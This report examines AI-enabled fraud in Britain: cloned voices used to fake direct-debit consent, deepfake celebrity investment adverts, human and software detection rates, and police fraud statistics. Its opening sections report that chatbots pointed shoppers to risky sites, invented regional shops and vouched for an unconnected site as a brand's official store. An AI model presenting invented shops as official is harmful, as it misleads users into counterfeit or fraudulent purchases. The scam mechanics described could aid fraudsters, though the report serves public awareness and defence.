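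*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the test, explains that Podqi's definition of "risky" covered suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned web addresses as well as shops impersonating a brand. The count also included answers that mentioned a site only to warn against it. About 9% of the 6,795 answers from the three chatbots contained a risky site, but only roughly one in 20 recommended one. Some of the recommended sites would have sent buyers counterfeit goods rather than nothing, and others were not operating.

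Podqi tested in two rounds within one month, and the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7%. The companies may have improved their filters, or the results may vary from week to week. Because the share changed so much in that time, any single percentage is a poor guide to what a shopper would see today.

Questions about international delivery or regional websites were much more dangerous than others. Podqi found risky addresses in 16% of the answers to these questions, and the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity described an unconnected website as the official shop of the streetwear brand Stüssy and vouched for the goods. The Russell & Bromley case is similar because shoppers were looking for an official site that didn't exist.

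Customers of small firms face more risk. In Podqi's test, risky links appeared about twice as often for lesser-known brands as for well-known ones. Netcraft noticed a similar pattern in 2025, when regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global companies. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* suggests that models are more likely to make up an address for a small firm because their training data contains less about such firms.

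Ordinary search engines return scam sites too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) collected 125,555 different web domains from AI and traditional search engines and found that 439 of them, about one in 286, were malicious. Different engines tended to return the same malicious domains for the same question. Taking a fake shop offline should therefore protect people whether they use AI or traditional search.

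AI search may even be better at ignoring older tricks. Netcraft cites a Fudan University study in which AI search tools filtered out 99.78% of traditional attempts to manipulate search rankings. But material written specifically for these tools doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached their answers. Chatbots also present results differently. Landymore argues that they give their answers as definitive while revealing little about how they reached them, and that people tend to trust them uncritically.

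Netcraft, Podqi and the security company ESET all sell protection against fake websites, so they benefit when the problem looks serious. ESET New Zealand's *Kiwis Warned as AI Search Results Direct Users to Scam Sites* (2026) said that ChatGPT was "routinely" directing users to unsafe websites, including fake shops, but gave no rate. All three companies counted links, which does not show whether anyone clicked on them or lost money.

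The AI companies accept that the problem exists. OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results and had acted on those it had found. After Podqi's test, OpenAI and Google said they were still improving their accuracy and their protection against deceptive sites, according to Antipov. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate. None of these replies included a count of scam links or of the people who followed them, although the companies could produce one far more easily than Ask Silver or NTS.

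## Cloned voices used for direct debits and fake emergencies

In the scheme that NTS disclosed on 5 February 2026, criminals use a clone of the victim's voice to convince a business or payment provider that the victim has agreed to a direct debit. Unlike a fake shop, this scheme can take money without the victim deciding to pay.

### From survey call to direct debit

The scheme starts with a call about a "lifestyle survey", according to National Trading Standards' *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims’ voices cloned*. The caller asks about the person's circumstances, health and finances. The criminals record the call, which gives them personal details and a voice to clone.

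They then use recordings of a cloned voice as "proof" that the victim gave permission, according to The Independent's *Criminals clone elderly victims’ voices with AI to set up direct debits*. NTS believes the survey callers pass or sell the details to other criminal groups, which set up the payments.

Council officers have seen this trade in personal details. Staffordshire Trading Standards' *Trading Standards Intercept Telephone Lists Used By Scammers* describes lists of residents. Officers believed scammers had targeted many of them several times as their details were sold on. Some residents later received debt collection letters for payments they had not made. The lists are not evidence of voice cloning.

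Victims often don't realise that money is leaving their accounts. They never hear the clone, so being good at recognising fake voices would not protect them.

NTS does not make clear whether the company collecting the direct debit is honest or controlled by the criminals. It says that the clones deceive "even legitimate businesses", which suggests that an honest company hears the fake voice and sets up the payment. But a direct debit pays the company that collects it, so an outside criminal would need some way to profit, such as a sales commission. The criminals may instead control the company and keep the recording to show a bank if the victim complains.

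### Why a recording counts as consent

Bacs, which processes direct debits in the UK, allows approved businesses to sign up customers by telephone without a signature. The business's own bank must approve the script. Staff using Bedford College Group's script, *Paperless Direct Debit*, ask whether the payer holds a UK account and is the only person who needs to authorise payments from it. The business takes the account details and sends the instruction electronically to the payer's bank, which has no part in the conversation.

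This makes the business responsible for checking who is on the line. Bacs' *Paperless Direct Debit* tells businesses to verify the customer's identity, address and account details. Software can check that an account number is valid, but Bacs' *FAQs* warns that this does not show whose account it is. Bacs considers fraud "extremely unlikely" because businesses also use credit reference checks, the electoral register or their own customer records. Someone who has answered a long survey about their life and finances may have given a criminal much of the information used in those checks.

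Bacs recommends that businesses keep some confirmation of a telephone sign-up, such as a voice recording. A recording is the nearest equivalent to the signed form that a business can produce if a customer later denies agreeing to a paper direct debit.

The business has a financial reason to keep proof of the customer's permission, because it may have to cover the refund without it. Guidance from ClubRight lists a valid direct debit instruction among the evidence businesses can use to challenge a refund claim. In one case that went to the Financial Ombudsman Service, Co-op Bank reversed a refund after the business produced a statement showing that it had given notice of the payment. That dispute didn't involve cloned voices, but it shows why a convincing recording would be useful to a fraudster.

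A fake recording is no more valid than a forged signature, and Bacs holds the business liable for forged signatures. But it is hard for the victim to show that the recording is fake.

The victim should also get a warning by post or email, since the business must normally confirm a telephone sign-up within three working days. NTS does not explain why these confirmations fail to alert people. They may go to an address the criminals supplied, or the victim may take them for junk mail. A company involved in the fraud might not send one.

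### Operation Derdap and the evidence of cloning

NTS disclosed the scheme alongside results from Operation Derdap, which targets scam calls. Derdap began in 2022, after NTS found that cold callers were pressuring people into giving personal and financial details, then taking continuous payments from their accounts. In the six months before the February 2026 announcement, the operation blocked nearly 21 million scam calls and shut down 2,000 phone numbers.

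These figures cover scam calls and the phone numbers used to make them. They do not show how many calls led to a cloned voice, and most may have been unrelated to cloning.

NTS also published a case study involving a different use of technology. In July 2025, its investigators studied the 500 most troublesome numbers recorded by trueCall, which monitors about 10,000 call-blocking devices in the UK. They found 78 new numbers linked to one internet telephone provider. The callers offered free or government-backed loft insulation checks, using pre-recorded scripts in British accents to hide that the call centre was in India. Agents then visited homes and charged inflated prices for insulation. Later callers told the same people that the insulation was unsafe and charged them again to remove it. About 90% of the people called had registered with the Telephone Preference Service, which bars marketing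 calls made without consent.

NTS traced 300 million of these calls since February 2025 to a US-based company. NTS also estimated that its own work prevented 43 million calls in three months, twice the number Derdap reported blocking in six months. The 43 million may include calls the criminals never got to make, but NTS does not explain the difference.

Even 21 million is small compared with the number of scam calls people report. In the October 2025 survey that NTS also used for its warning about fake adverts, UK adults said they received an average of seven scam calls or texts a month, and 21% said they received them most days, including 9% every day. Seven a month across the adult population is more than 370 million, compared with the roughly 3.5 million calls Derdap blocked each month. The comparison is rough because the survey included texts and relied on people's memories.

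NTS has published much less about the cloning itself. Its statement refers to "new evidence" but doesn't describe it. The statement doesn't give the number of victims, total losses or typical payment, and it doesn't name any business or bank that a clone deceived. It also doesn't explain how investigators established that the voices were cloned. A criminal who had recorded a survey call could instead have edited the victim's real answers without using AI. *Warnings of new scam that uses an AI clone* (Coyle, 2026) and *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* (Ramsey) repeat the NTS account without adding a victim's story.

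NTS may be withholding details to protect an investigation, and its Scams Team works directly with people who receive these calls, so its warning is good reason to think the scheme exists. The warning doesn't indicate how common the scheme is.

### The relative in trouble

In the better-known voice scam, criminals use the cloned voice on the victim. A parent or grandparent answers the phone and hears what sounds like a relative in tears, saying they have had an accident or been arrested and need money immediately. The caller may ask for secrecy or hand the phone to a supposed lawyer or police officer. Without a clone, criminals have to rely on panic and a bad line to disguise the voice.

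British evidence that criminals use cloned voices in fake family emergencies is weak. Ramsey mentions criminals "impersonating a loved one and requesting money for help", but gives no victim, date or loss. NTS's February statement doesn't mention family emergency calls.

Academic interviews contain some accounts, though none from a named British victim. A participant in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of how blind and partially sighted people prove their identity, said older people she knew had received fake emergency calls with AI-generated voices. Her family later agreed on code words. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, one of whom had recently escaped an impersonation scam by asking the caller a question about the family.

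Neither account establishes that the caller used a clone. People seldom record a call from a distressed relative, so there is usually no audio to examine afterwards. Someone who was sure they heard their grandson may conclude that the caller must have used AI, when an actor with a few details from social media would have been enough to convince them.

The evidence is much better for a political call in the United States. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded message in President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) recounts that the recording survived and investigators identified the man who made it. The political consultant behind the message was fined $6 million. A British family emergency case with a recording or a court judgment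 would be similarly persuasive.

### Can listeners tell?

Experiments can at least show whether a cloned voice would be good enough to fool people. Researchers usually play listeners a mixture of real and AI-generated voices and ask which is which. The hit rate is the share of fakes that listeners catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real voices they wrongly call fake. Both matter, because a listener who called every voice fake would have a perfect hit rate without being able to tell real from fake.

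Barrington and colleagues used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers. They played clips averaging about five seconds to 300 people. The listeners recognized 60.8% of the clones as fake and wrongly called 32.6% of the real voices fake. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, which is slightly encouraging because a fake emergency call would last longer than five seconds.

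British listeners did worse in a study by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*. Fifty UK residents heard single sentences from 40 real speakers and from clones of the same speakers. They called 58% of the clones human, compared with 62% of the real voices, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, 50 other people also heard generic AI voices that copied nobody, and the figures rose to 70% for clones and 72% for real voices. Listeners could usually identify the generic voices as AI, so the clones may have seemed more human by comparison. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues.

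Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on the same recordings in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. Participants judged the voices correctly 54% of the time, slightly better than guessing. Their confidence did not predict whether they were right about voices, but it somewhat predicted whether they were right about faces.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes the largest experiment, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about real speech and fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and mistook 35.9% of the real clips for fakes. In a similar game in 2021, players caught 72.9% of the fakes but mistook only 27.3% of the real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech without getting better at catching fakes.

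The average covers both old and new software, which players detected at different rates. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. The players had chosen to take part and were mostly young. Müller works for a company that sells synthetic speech.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the recent experiments that used scam scripts. People and generic AI voices read openings for calls about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize, including "um" and "uh". The 22 listeners judged 37.5% of the 16 clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The exact figure is unreliable with so few listeners and only two human speakers, but hesitation was clearly a poor test of whether a voice was real.

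A short lesson doesn't seem to help much either. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of practice with labelled examples. The speakers' brain activity began to differ between human and AI voices, but their answers barely improved.

All these experiments used voices that the listeners didn't know, but a mother has heard her son speak for decades. The evidence on familiar voices is mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which listeners correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people rated clones of a friend as no more trustworthy than real recordings, and sometimes less, while strangers tended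 to prefer the clones. This suggests that friends notice something is wrong, but the researchers asked for impressions and did not test whether anyone could spot the fake.

### A hundred urgent calls

Suppose someone receives 100 urgent calls, 10 of them fake, and judges them as accurately as Müller and Choong's players did. They would catch seven of the fakes and believe three. They would also reject 32 of the 90 genuine calls, making about 35 mistakes in total. Only seven of the 39 calls they rejected would be fake.

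The same calculation gives similar results for the other experiments with separate figures for real and fake voices. The rates for Ivory and colleagues come from their published shares of all answers.

| Experiment | Listeners | Fakes caught | Real voices called fake | Mistakes in 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 33% | 33 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 42% | 38% | 40 |
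| Lavan and colleagues, with generic AI voices added | 50 | 30% | 28% | 32 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 51% | 44% | 44 |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 36% | 35 |

Someone who believed every caller would make only 10 mistakes, fewer than in any of these experiments, but they would be on the calls that cost money. Rejecting a genuine call does little harm if the listener then rings the relative back, but a great deal if they ignore a child who really is in hospital.

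The proportion of fakes in this example is invented. The real proportion is probably far lower for most families, which would make false alarms an even larger share of the mistakes. The listeners also knew that some voices were fake, while a frightened grandparent may not consider the possibility.

Barrington and colleagues ran another test that comes closer to that situation. They played 304 people pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said it was the same person 83% of the time, compared with 11% for two different people with similar voices. At the 83% rate, a listener would accept about eight of the 10 fake calls as the relative's voice.

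### Experts and bank voice recognition

If a victim disputes a recording, a specialist could compare it with the victim's real voice. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the three examiners who regularly do this work for criminal cases in the Czech Republic. The examiners listened, without their usual tools, to genuine recordings and Czech clones from a commercial service. One caught only four of the 16 fake sentences but accepted every genuine one. The other caught all 16 fakes but also rejected 11 of the 16 genuine sentences. They had marked almost all their wrong answers as uncertain.

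One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual software, which scores how strongly a recording supports the claim that a particular person is speaking. A score above 1 favours that claim. Genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388, and clones made with older software all scored below 1. Three of the four clones from the commercial service scored above 1. The examiner raised no suspicion of AI about two of them, despite knowing that some recordings were fake. The test was very small, but it shows that a voice comparison can support a false claim of consent.

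Banks that use voice recognition make a similar comparison, checking later calls against a sample the customer has provided. The system looks for a close match because it has to allow for colds, tiredness and bad lines. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) gives this as one reason not to treat a voice like a fingerprint.

Matching a voice and checking that a human produced it are separate tasks, so a voice recognition system that does only the matching may accept a clone. Friends Against Scams has warned that criminals can get past some banks' voice recognition in this way. Malinka and colleagues did not test a bank's system, which might combine voice matching with other checks. The direct debit scheme may not have involved voice recognition at all, because the business takes the customer's instruction and the bank is not on the call.

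A bank can add software that checks for signs of synthetic speech. Müller and Choong's detector correctly classified 94.5% of clips, far more than their human players did, but its accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from one of the newer types of system. Detectors also tend to do worse on voices from software they were not trained on, and criminals can switch software.

Dropping voice recognition altogether would make banking harder for some customers. Participants in *Essential, Yet Overlooked* explained that blind people often can't use checks that depend on photographs or a camera. One participant feared that, for them, voice verification may be "precisely the channel most vulnerable" to AI.

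## Fake videos of trusted people

Fake videos add a familiar face to the cloned voice. Their best-documented use in Britain is to advertise investments that don't exist, often using the faces of Martin Lewis and Keir Starmer, the former prime minister. In July 2023, *WARNING* (Shaw and Lekarski, 2023) alerted readers of MoneySavingExpert, the website Lewis founded, to an early example. Lewis appeared to sit in his office and recommend "Quantum AI", supposedly an investment project of Elon Musk's. Three years later, Lewis said he was "losing this battle" (Puri, 2026, *'I'm Losing This Battle'*). An elderly disabled woman had written to tell him she had lost her life savings to a scheme that used his identity.

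### The Quantum AI videos

In autumn 2025 Which? found eight YouTube videos promoting Quantum AI, with more than 17,000 views between them. Which?'s *Big Tech failing to protect millions* describes two of them. In one, a fake Starmer gave the impression that the government backed the scheme and that it carried almost no risk. In the other, a fake Lewis called it a "government-backed AI tool" that was earning thousands of people a daily income from a £200 deposit. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had warned about Quantum AI in May. YouTube removed all eight videos after Which? reported them.

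The criminals seem to have started from real footage. Which? traced one of the videos to a generic clip of a newsreader. It believes that another Starmer video, reported by a Reddit user, began as a genuine interview. An older Starmer advert used a 2023 speech on energy that he gave in Scotland, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024).

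The adverts were cheap to run. The Bureau counted 321 Quantum AI adverts in the UK that Meta had labelled as political. They cost between £15,000 and £31,000 in total and drew up to 1.2 million views. At 1.2 million views, each view cost between one and three pence, so one £200 deposit would pay for at least 7,500 more views. The Bureau thinks the real totals were much higher, because many adverts did not carry the label.

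Ramsey's *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* identified five more fake videos in 2026, which had reached 11,840 accounts on Facebook and Instagram. One altered genuine podcast clips of the influencer Andrew Tate. Others from the same page appeared to be entirely AI-generated and claimed someone had made $80,000 in a week.

### From the advert to the blocked withdrawal

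Someone who clicks on these adverts usually lands on an imitation news page. For *We exposed a global AI scam*, Ramsey followed 25 Quantum AI adverts to 24 websites, most of which copied the BBC, the Daily Mirror, CNN or another news outlet. The false article repeats the celebrity's endorsement, and a form collects the visitor's name, telephone number and email address. The site behind the 2026 adverts made visitors watch another seemingly AI-generated clip before inviting them to check for "available spots".

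After that, people carry out most of the scam. Ramsey filled in the forms and received dozens of calls a day from "financial advisers", who read from a script and asked for at least £200 to £250 immediately. Other callers were sometimes audible in the background. In a similar fraud, 85 call handlers and support staff in Tbilisi, Georgia, took $35 million from at least 6,179 people, according to a Guardian report on leaked files, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That is an average of almost $5,700 each, far more than the first deposit these schemes usually ask for.

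The callers show victims a profit on a small deposit to persuade them to put in the larger sums they end up losing. Balaram, one of the victims Ramsey interviewed, saw his $250 appear to double in two days. Criminals who control the trading website can display any balance they like, without trading or using AI.

Victims discover the fraud when they try to withdraw money. The Surrey Police and Crime Commissioner's *PCC urges public to Question EVERYTHING after Surrey victim loses £20,000* describes "David", a retired engineer who saw a fake Lewis video on Facebook. He put in £200, watched it grow over a few months and added £5,000. When the account showed £25,000, he asked to withdraw some of it. The fraudsters demanded £5,000 in "liquidity" or "security" payments, then another £10,000 for "faster payments". About three quarters of his loss came after he asked for the withdrawal, months after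 he saw the video.

*How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025) describes the same thing happening to "Karen", a 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast. She saw Starmer and the broadcaster Piers Morgan discussing investment bonds in a Facebook advert, and later that day a video of Lewis promoting what seemed to be the same bonds. She thought both were news and left her contact details. Two polite "bond traders" phoned within days. She lost £2,350, including £2,000 she paid to release her earlier investment. The caller heard her sobbing and said he would help her. Her bank, Halifax, covered the loss after Which? took up the case.

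Des Healey, a kitchen fitter from Brighton, lost far more. In August 2023 he saw a Facebook advert in which Lewis appeared to endorse a Musk investment scheme in a television interview from home. Healey left his details and got a call within 10 minutes, according to the BBC's *'I was scammed out of £75k by Martin Lewis deepfake advert'*. A man calling himself Carl, who claimed more than 20 years' experience as a financial adviser, took £1,000 and soon appeared to return it. Healey then put in his life savings of £5,000. Carl told him he had to invest £10,000 to get his savings back, and Healey eventually took out four loans totalling £70,000.

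The video had persuaded Healey to leave a phone number, and Carl then talked him into borrowing money. The scam ended when Healey's son listened to one of the calls and wondered why a bank or call centre would be playing a rap song. Healey had lost £76,000. Two lenders cancelled their loans, but he still owed £20,000 plus almost £6,000 in interest when the BBC reported his story. He had seen Lewis say on television that he never endorses such schemes, and could not explain why he believed this one.

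### What the Scam Ad Alerts recorded

The ASA, the advertising regulator, collects reports of suspected scam adverts and sends alerts to the platforms and advertising companies that can remove them. According to the ASA's *A year in scams*, 2,589 reports led to 169 alerts in 2025, or about one for every 15 reports. Several people reporting the same advert may explain some of the gap.

Most of the celebrity adverts were for cryptocurrency and other investments, though some sold products such as weight-loss supplements. They impersonated people including Starmer, Musk, the politician Nigel Farage, the BBC presenter Naga Munchetty and the television doctor Hilary Jones. The ASA also saw many adverts for fake shops, and sent more than 20 alerts about adverts in mobile games, where it had previously received very few reports.

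Only 10 of the 169 alerts concerned deepfake videos, all of them for cryptocurrency scams. Many more of the adverts and websites appeared to use AI in other ways, such as to create fake news footage or pictures of invented shop owners. The 10 alerts are weak evidence of how common deepfake adverts are, because the ASA depends on reports from the public, and people who believe a video have no reason to report it.

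In response to 96% of the alerts, platforms confirmed within 48 hours that they had removed the advert, up from 70% in 2024 and well above the ASA's target of 80%. This covers only the adverts the ASA knew about. Cavaglieri found adverts for a false BBC story about Lewis that were online for only two days, and considers that long enough to catch people. Cavaglieri also cites the research company Fenimore Harper, which found that rogue advertisers had paid Meta for more than 250 adverts about Starmer in one month. The ASA sent fewer alerts than that in all of 2025, across all subjects and platforms.

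### Fake doctors and live face-swapping

Age UK warns that criminals have also copied the faces and voices of television doctors to advertise miracle cures and diet gummies. The product may never arrive or may not work, or the purchase may commit the buyer to repeated card payments. Someone who replaces a prescribed medicine with the product could also become ill.

Hilary Jones is the clearest British example. Many of the adverts in mobile games promoted weight-loss pills, and the pages they linked to often mentioned Jones and the medicines regulator. The ASA's account is good evidence that criminals used Jones's name to sell pills, but not that they used a fake video, since all 10 of the ASA's deepfake alerts were about cryptocurrency.

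In romance fraud, the criminal pretends to be in love with the victim and then asks for money. A video call used to be a reasonable way to check a stranger's photographs, but software can now replace a caller's face during the call. Age UK says the fakes can pass the old test of asking the person to turn their head or wave a hand.

The evidence that this happens often is weak. *Viet Nam News* reported in December 2025 that Vietnam had arrested three South Korean men linked to a "deepfake romance-scam ring", a case cited in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026). The newspaper reported arrests, not convictions, and "deepfake" could refer to profile pictures or recorded clips rather than live calls. Age UK gives no British case. Lunn writes in *How to spot the newest AI scams coming for your money* that romance fraudsters often avoid video calls, which suggests that many still manage without face-swapping.

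### Can people spot a fake video?

Three experiments published in 2026 report separate results for real and fake clips. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026) used the most realistic material of the three, clips of public figures with sound from YouTube and other public sources. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed American undergraduates 70 clips of strangers talking, with fakes made by older face-swapping methods. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested students on silent clips of people addressing a camera, a press room or an interviewer. Some of its fakes came from two collections of altered faces and lip movements, and others from recent software that generates the whole scene.

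| Experiment | Viewers | Length of clips | Fakes caught | Real clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Goh | 195 | Usually under a minute | 72% | 79% |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | 10 seconds | 50% | 75% |
| Shykula and colleagues, first collection of altered faces | About 118 | 5 seconds | 75% | 76% |
| Shykula and colleagues, second collection of altered faces | About 118 | 5 seconds | 70% | 73% |
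| Shykula and colleagues, fully generated scenes | About 118 | 5 seconds | 53% | 76% |

Viewers accepted about three quarters of the real clips in every test, but the share of fakes they caught varied widely, with much of the variation depending on the software used to make them. Among the fully generated clips, the students tested by Shykula and colleagues caught 77% of the fakes from one program and 25% of those from another. They also called 24% of the real clips fake, so they probably couldn't see anything wrong with the second program's fakes.

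Viewers don't seem to know when they are being fooled. Chen and Goh's participants, aged 21 to 40, were as confident about the fakes as about the real clips, although they judged the fakes less accurately. A gut feeling may not help either. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people watched celebrity videos, and found no significant difference between responses to the real clips and to the deepfakes. Lookalikes did produce a clear difference.

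### Can software do better?

Automated detectors do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites research on an older set of clips, where detectors were right 87.5% to 97.5% of the time and people were right 63.3% of the time.

As with cloned voices, detectors do much worse on unfamiliar fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues tried two video detectors on clips that neither had trained on, and the detectors got 49% and 39% right. The better one caught 83% of the fakes but also called 86% of the real videos fake, which would make it useless for checking adverts. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. All nine scored between 76 and 94 on one collection of altered faces, but only between 44 and 70 on fully generated scenes. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people averaged 75.3% on a mixture of real and partly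 or wholly fake clips, better than every detector tested.

Retraining a detector on new examples can make it better or worse. When Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from a single recent program, its average score rose from 76 to 82. When they used clips from a different program, the score fell to 72. A platform that relies on such a detector would have to keep collecting new fakes and checking that each update had not made the detector worse.

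### A test clip and an advert on a phone

An advert on Facebook is harder to examine than most test clips because platforms compress videos, which removes some of the traces that detectors look for. Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained four detectors on original clips and then tested them on copies shared through Facebook and YouTube. The detectors missed many more fakes in the shared copies. Retraining them on shared clips, or on clips compressed in the same way, recovered much of the lost performance.

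Poor picture quality makes fakes harder for people to spot too. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), viewers scored more than eight points higher, on the same kind of scale, when clips were high-resolution. A phone screen probably makes small flaws even harder to see.

Like the listeners in the voice experiments, these viewers knew to look for fakes. Shykula and colleagues' students could also replay each clip up to 10 times, while someone scrolling through Facebook may watch an advert only once. But a scam advert usually has sound, lasts longer than five seconds and shows somebody the viewer knows. It also makes a claim the viewer can check. The first two differences make an advert harder to spot than the clips and the others make it easier, so none of the percentages in the table reliably estimates how many people a Martin Lewis advert would fool.

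### What video added to an old fraud

Celebrity investment scams are older than the AI videos. Eight victims of Quantum AI complained to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, between 2020 and 2024, the first about three years before the warning about the Lewis video. Which? exposed paid adverts for fake investments on Google and Bing in 2021, and on Facebook in 2022.

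The version with still photographs worked in much the same way, with a deposit, a website and callers, none of which depended on video. Which?'s *What is the Quantum AI scam?* describes an advert with a picture of Musk that had already appeared in other scams. The advert promised €5,000 a week for an investment of €250 and set a short deadline. People who reviewed websites linked to the scheme complained of being "hounded relentlessly" by calls.

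Scammers can cause large losses with a fake news story and persuasive phone staff, without a deepfake. One man told Which? that he had lost more than £162,000 after reading what he took for a genuine BBC article on Yahoo, Cavaglieri reports. When he rang the company, "very personable and professional" staff encouraged him to invest much more and to take out loans. His account doesn't mention a video, yet he lost more than twice as much as Healey, though two cases can't show which method usually costs victims more.

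Unlike a photograph, a video lets criminals stage an event with dialogue and applause, which viewers think they have witnessed. Lipson's *Investment scams surge* describes "Kate", a retiree from Yorkshire who saw a clip of what looked like the BBC's *Question Time*. In the fake clip, Farage accused Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, of hiding the fact that people could earn millions by investing. Bailey stormed off, the audience clapped and Farage gave out a phone number. Kate rang it because she thought the exchange was already public and she needed to act quickly. She lost £200, and her bank stopped payments totalling £17,000.

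Other victims also describe the videos as persuasive. Robert, whom Ramsey interviewed, found a fake Musk interview on a breakfast show "very convincing" and lost £250. These cases are good evidence that video draws some people in, but they don't show how many of them would have responded to a photograph or an article instead. Meta and Google could find out by comparing how many people click on still and video adverts for the same scheme.

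It can be hard to confirm what a victim saw, even in a single case. "Mark", whose calls with scammers were among the leaked recordings, remembers that it started with a video of the broadcaster Ben Fogle trading. According to OCCRP's *Celebrities Voice Anger And Frustration Over Online Scam Ads That Target Fans*, Fogle and his lawyers looked for the footage but never found it.

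## How much fraud involves AI

The main British count of AI-enabled fraud comes from reports to the police. In 2026 the City of London Police published its first annual assessment of Report Fraud data, covering the year to March. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports, up from 193 the year before, and the losses linked to these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million.

Investment fraud made up the largest share of these reports. Victims commonly described AI-generated videos in which a trusted public figure appeared to endorse a scheme. Some believed criminals had cloned a voice to get past telephone banking security, though victims can rarely confirm this.

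### A large rise from a small base

Reports rose by 763, or 395%, to almost five times the previous year's number. The average loss per report also rose, from about £6,200 to £10,000, so total losses grew eightfold. With so few reports, a handful of large losses can shift these averages. A single £1 million loss would be more than a tenth of the latest total.

The Financial Conduct Authority probably used the same figure for a warning covered in Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026). The headline describes a rise in investment scams, but the police count includes AI-related reports of every kind.

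AI-related reports are still a tiny part of the total. Report Fraud recorded £3.2 billion in fraud losses in the same year, according to The Record's *UK account-hack losses surge as new reporting system exposes hidden cases*. AI-linked losses made up 0.3% of that, compared with about 0.05% a year earlier.

The share of reports is about as small, although the periods don't match exactly. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) left police-recorded fraud out of its bulletin for the year to March 2026 because the police had paused the supply of data while changing systems. Its next bulletin has figures for the year to June, when people reported 348,944 frauds directly to Report Fraud. On that basis, victims identified AI in roughly one report in 365, or about one in 430 if the 64,608 reports of hacking and other cyber crime are included.

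AI-related reports make up a small share even of investment fraud reports. The City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* counts 34,673 reports and £879.8 million in losses that year. If all 956 AI-related reports had concerned investment fraud, they would make up less than 3% of those reports and about 1% of the losses. The average loss per investment fraud report was about £25,400, two and a half times the average for AI-related reports.

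### Why the count may be wrong

Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and those in the direct debit scheme never hear the cloned voice. Many other victims never contact the police, perhaps because they are embarrassed or their bank has already refunded them.

American figures suggest that the British count misses a lot of AI-related fraud. The FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that AI-linked cases accounted for $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, or about 7%. The same share of Britain's investment fraud losses would be about £65 million, nearly seven times what the police linked to AI across all types of crime. Some schemes, including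 Quantum AI, have taken money from people on both sides of the Atlantic, so differences in recording probably explain much of the gap.

The FBI said only that its count of scams involving AI could be too low. iTnews went further and took the figures as a sign that most American victims had failed to recognise that AI was used on them. That doesn't follow, because many of the scams outside the count may not have used AI.

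Some victims may also wrongly blame AI, just as participants in the voice and video experiments often mistook genuine recordings for fakes. A victim of Quantum AI might mention AI only because it is in the scheme's name.

The growth from 193 to 956 is even less certain than the count itself. NTS published its warning about cloned voices in February 2026, before the second year ended, and such publicity prompts victims to consider whether AI was involved. Report Fraud also launched in December 2025 and was designed to collect more useful information than Action Fraud had. ONS warns that year-on-year changes may partly reflect the new way of recording offences.

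The number of victims reporting a financial loss from hacked accounts rose from 226 to 2,325, and 92% of those reports came in the second half of the year, around the time of the switch to a new reporting system. The police attributed part of the rise to better recording. They were referring only to hacking, but AI-related reports came through the same service, so their number may have been affected too. A monthly breakdown of the 956 AI-related reports would help to show whether they jumped at the same time.

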